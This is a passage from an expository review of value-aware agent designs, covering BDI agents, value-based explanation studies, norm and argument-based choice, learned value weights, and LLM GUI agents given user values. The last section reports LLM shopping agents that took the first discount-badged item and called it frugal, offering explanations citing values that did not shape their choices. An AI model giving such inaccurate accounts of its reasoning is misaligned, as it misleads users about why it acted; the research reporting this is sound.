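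The designer should also look for dominated options, which are no better than some alternative on any value and worse on at least one. The Government Analysis Function recommends doing this before any weighting. In the meal example, no meal is dominated at first, because each has some advantage over every other. But once desire is satisfied and drops out, the frozen meal dominates both pizzas. If a solver returns a dominated option, the program, the formula or the inputs contain an error.

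Finally, the designer can vary the weights to see whether the winner changes. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives an example in which one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. When the weight of one criterion rises from 50% to 60%, with small cuts to two others, the second option leads by 83 to 82.5. In the printed meal case, toast overtakes the frozen meal if the salience of health falls below about 0.46 while the others stay at 1. The designer needs to vary the annotations too. The frozen meal would still win if its effect on health fell from +10 to −1, so a moderate error in that number would not change the choice.

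## Explaining choices, and later ways to represent values

A designer can check the robot's numbers in advance, but a user who wanted pizza and gets a frozen meal will still ask why. Cranefield and colleagues expected that values would make such choices easier to explain, but left the mechanism to future work. Three of the four researchers later worked with Galina Sidorenko to build one, a program that answers questions of the form "why did you do X?" about a BDI agent (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2021, *Why Bad Coffee?*).

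### Assembling an explanation

The program follows the psychologist Bertram Malle, who argues that people explain their actions with three kinds of reason: beliefs, desires and valuings. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome, such as enjoying snow. *Why Bad Coffee?* represents valuings as preferences between options, based on properties such as price. These preferences are more specific than the values in the 2017 paper, because being cheap is a property of one cup of coffee, whereas wealth matters to many decisions.

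In the example, Jo is an academic visiting another university who needs coffee. The kitchen machine is free, but it makes bad coffee and requires a staff card. His colleague Ann has a machine that makes good coffee, and he can use it if she is in her office. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. The designer annotates each option with its quality, cost and distance. Jo cares most about quality.

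The program works from the agent's goal tree and a record of the actions it performed. Suppose Ann is out and Jo buys coffee at the shop. The program first reports that Jo had money, which made the purchase possible. It then looks for options that were impossible and reports that Ann's absence from her office ruled them out. Finally, it compares the shop with Jo's other possible actions and reports that he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

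The program can also cite the agent's goal, or explain a step by what it made possible, such as paying in order to get the coffee. It includes any earlier attempt that failed. For example, if Jo walked to Ann's office and found that she had left for a meeting, his explanation for going to the shop would mention that he tried and failed to get coffee from her machine.

The meal robot would need a modified version of this explanation method. Each coffee option's annotation covers the whole trip, so comparing the annotations at the point of choice gives the real reason. In the meal tree, the first choice affects only the user's desire, so an explanation based on it alone would make the frozen meal look like a mistake. The program would have to compare each meal's total effects and mention the user's current needs, which also affect the choice.

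### Which explanations people preferred

Winikoff and colleagues tested the idea with 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read the coffee scenario, learned which coffee the agent had fetched, and ranked five explanations:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Valuing and beliefs | "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money" |
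| Abstract valuing | "This is the best possible coffee available" |
| Concrete valuing | "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop" |
| Beliefs | "I've no money; Ann was in her room" |
| Goal and beliefs | "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room" |

Participants preferred the concrete valuing and the combination of valuing and beliefs to the other three explanations. In two of the three groups, they also preferred the combination to the concrete valuing. The abstract valuing ranked last in every group except the one whose agent had gone to the shop, which had the best coffee. A valuing therefore helps most when it names the alternatives and the properties that distinguish them.

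The second survey described a software personal assistant and recruited mainly among students. Participants again ranked five explanations, this time with different mixtures of beliefs, valuings, goals and links between earlier and later steps. Valuings were most strongly associated with a high ranking. Participants also liked beliefs and goals, but not links. However, only the longest explanation contained links, so participants may have disliked its length instead.

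Both studies measured which explanations people liked, but not whether people could then predict the agent's behaviour or knew when to distrust it, although the project aimed to support an appropriate level of trust. A popular explanation also doesn't mean that the agent chose well. In the published meal example, the robot could truthfully explain choosing the local pizza by the user's enjoyment and the healthy walk, even though the frozen meal scores better on the method's own formula.

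### Preferences instead of a total

Two of the 2017 authors have since combined value annotations with a different way of choosing. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, want agents to take account of norms, here meaning explicit rules that an agent can break at a price. Their example is a commuter who can walk, share a ride, drive or use public transport, where passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine. The designer turns this norm into a small goal-plan tree:

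```
goal: deal with the ticket rule
  plan: ride without a ticket   (if a passenger)
        valuing: expected fine, loss of reputation
  plan: buy a ticket            (if a passenger)
        valuing: ticket price, spent on the public good
  plan: do nothing              (if the rule does not apply)
```

The designer then links this tree to the public transport plan at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. The agent also considers the ticket and the fine when it decides how to travel, so the norm can lead it to drive instead.

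The agent chooses using preference rules. In the example, it prefers faster options, and chooses the cheaper of two that are equally fast. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster than it is, so public transport counts as equally fast as driving. The agent also multiplies any spending on the public good by a factor, which is below 1 if it values such spending.

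The code sets the ticket price at 1 and the expected fine at 1.5. With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5 and the agent buys it, but with a factor of 2, it counts as 2 and the agent knowingly rides without one. The decision changes at a factor of 1.5, so an agent that treats the ticket like any other expense would still buy one. The loss of reputation has no effect because these rules compare only speed and cost.

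Winikoff and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with the idea of annotating options in this way, and value it because they don't have to combine different criteria into a single utility. The 2017 annotations do keep the criteria separate, but the 2017 solver combined them into one total. The commuter's rules still use numbers and make sustainability worth exactly one step of speed, but they never add speed to cost.

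This has some advantages over a total. The rules can leave two options unranked, which suits a user who finds neither pizza nor the frozen meal better, though the platform's ordinary selection then decides between them. Preferences also still apply after a failure, whereas the 2017 recovery plan no longer uses values to choose. In one variation, the agent tries to reach the office, fails, and is late for a meeting. It works from home, even though this breaks a norm about home working, because punctuality ranks first in its preferences.

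The drawback is that the example's rules allow few trade-offs. An agent that doesn't value sustainability would pay any price for a faster journey. The rules also don't account for how well the user's values are currently satisfied, so they can't balance a treat today against health over the month. Because the agent doesn't look ahead, it can't detect that a series of steps will lead to a forbidden state, such as being on a train without a ticket. The designer has to forbid boarding without a ticket instead. The only evidence so far is a working program for this one scenario, with no users.

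### Arguments for and against a plan

An agent can also choose between plans without any numbers. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, let arguments compete, as Atkinson and colleagues did in the case of the diabetic without insulin. They do not cite the 2017 paper. Their robot has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. It ranks safety first, then keeping itself in good condition, then the neighbour's privacy. Three routes are available:

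| Route | Values in favour | Values against |
|---|---|---|
| Through the neighbour's garden | None | Privacy |
| By the normal path, crossing the road away from the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
| By the normal path and the crosswalk, then through water | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

Each entry is an argument. Arguments for different plans conflict, as do arguments for and against the same plan. An argument defeats one it conflicts with unless it rests on a less important value. The argument from safety therefore defeats the only argument for crossing away from the crosswalk. The objection to the water fails because it rests on a less important value than the safety argument for the crosswalk, so the robot crosses there and gets wet.

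The designer only has to rank the values and mark whether each action promotes or demotes them. The winning arguments also explain the choice. But the method ignores how large each effect is. If wealth were ranked first in the meal example, it would reject all four meals, because each one costs money and every argument for eating rests on a less important value. The 2017 solver would serve toast, which costs one point. The method also can't select a plan that affects no values, even if it is the only plan, because there is no argument for it.

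### Plans that suit a personality

Annotated plans can also make video game characters act according to their personality and mood. *VEsNA-Pro* (2026), by Gatti, Casale and colleagues, presents Pro-AgentSpeak(L), an extension of AgentSpeak that does this. Each character has a number from −1 to +1 for every fixed trait, such as conscientiousness, and every mood, such as suspicion. Plans have numbers on the same scales, and the character chooses the plan whose numbers best match its own.

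The program's choice depends on how it defines a match. Suppose Alice, whose conscientiousness is −0.4, is behind on a deadline when she is invited to a party. Going to the party has a conscientiousness of −1, and switching on her laptop has one of +0.05. If the program measures the distance between Alice's number and each action's, it chooses the laptop, because 0.45 is less than 0.6. If it multiplies the numbers, it chooses the party, because two negative numbers give a positive product.

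After a character carries out a plan, its moods change by amounts specified in the plan. Moods can reinforce themselves. If a plan makes a character more suspicious, plans suited to a suspicious mood become a better match the next time. In the 2017 model, by contrast, satisfying a value makes it less urgent.

Gatti and colleagues asked 93 people to read one of four office conversations and rate the personalities of the two characters. This gave eight profiles to compare with the designers' settings. Participants judged the direction of extraversion and neuroticism correctly in seven of the eight, conscientiousness in six, agreeableness in five and openness in one. Guessing would get about four right, so the evidence is good for only some of the traits. The developers had also written separate lines for different temperaments, so the ratings partly measure that writing.

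The paper cites the 2017 method as related work and describes it as using "societal or moral values". That description is too narrow, since three of the four values in the meal example are the user's own desire, health and wealth. The paper also presents its numerical dispositions, which change as the agent acts, as a difference from the 2017 method, but the value states in the 2017 model are also numerical and change as the agent acts.

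### Learning the numbers from behaviour

In all these systems, people write the annotations. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to learn them instead in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They separate what a value means in a particular domain from how much each person cares about it. These correspond roughly to the annotations and saliences of the 2017 method, which the paper does not cite.

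In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through the city and a highway that uses less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are:

```
city:     2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
highway:  2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4
```

The driver takes the highway, even though it is worse on the value they consider more important.

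To learn the scores, the program receives pairs of routes and a number y for how much better the first one serves a given value. If A is a route's true score on that value, then:

```
y = exp(A(first)) / (exp(A(first)) + exp(A(second)))
```

A result of 0.5 means the routes are equally good. Comparing the city route with the highway on efficiency gives about 0.57, a slight advantage for the city route. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these comparisons. The program needs the size of each advantage, not just which route is quicker, to determine whether the time saved on the city route justifies the extra fuel. If precise figures are unavailable, people could rate each route on a scale.

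The next stage learns a person's weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The program adjusts the weights until an agent using them would behave like the person.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated agents. In a firefighting scenario, the agents balanced professionalism against saving as many lives as possible. The program recovered their weights to within 0.002 and predicted over 99% of their preferences between courses of action. In a simulation based on Shanghai's roads, it predicted at least 95% of preferences but sometimes learned the wrong weights. For an agent that gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Cars tended to use less fuel on faster roads, so different weights could produce the same routes.

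This hardly matters for an agent that only chooses routes, but an agent that explains its choices might tell a user that it chose a road for sustainability, which the user doesn't care about. The wrong weights could also lead to bad choices in a new city where the quickest roads burn the most fuel.

The simulations were also easier than real life because the program had each agent's complete decision policy rather than a limited sample of choices, and the agents followed fixed weights. A person who eats salad after a week of pizza may have constant values but changing needs. The 2017 model represents those needs as shortfalls, but a fixed weighted sum does not. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means, which is not true of the two environmentalists who disagree about electric cars.

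Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, treats learning as part of a larger programme to build value-aware AI, which Osman defines as systems that identify and understand a person's value system, abide by it, and explain behaviour in terms of it. Osman cites the 2017 paper as an example of work on the decisions of individual agents, and considers value-based explanation underdeveloped. *Why Bad Coffee?* only partly fills that gap, because its explanations refer to properties such as price and quality instead of the user's general values.

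Osman also describes a project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona in which doctors judge whether the action taken in a patient's case promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each of four values: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. An algorithm will then search for formulas that fit their judgements.

### Giving a language model a value

A user can name a value in the instructions to an agent built on a language model and leave the model to interpret it. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing websites. Four agents attempted 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or booking a flight. The instructions included one of six values, such as frugality or tradition, one of six more concrete preferences, such as vegan food, or neither. The analysis covered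 427 completed runs.

The instructions did affect behaviour. Agents given the same value or preference followed more similar sequences of actions (average similarity score 0.17) than agents given different ones (0.08). Agents given neither tended to choose cheap or highly rated options.

But the agents were easily distracted. Six of the tasks had badges for discounts, bestsellers or popular choices. When given a value, the agent using GPT-4o took 2.6 steps on average on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. The tasks themselves may explain part of this difference, although it remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task. When asked to buy headphones frugally, agents consistently took the first pair with a discount badge and called it frugal, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. Others said they would look for a long-established café, then filtered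 by rating and picked the first result. All four agents date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues call this a gap between reasoning and action. The explanation program for BDI agents is less prone to this gap because it draws its reasons from the conditions and preferences that determined the choice, whereas a language model's explanation can include a value that had no influence on what the model bought.
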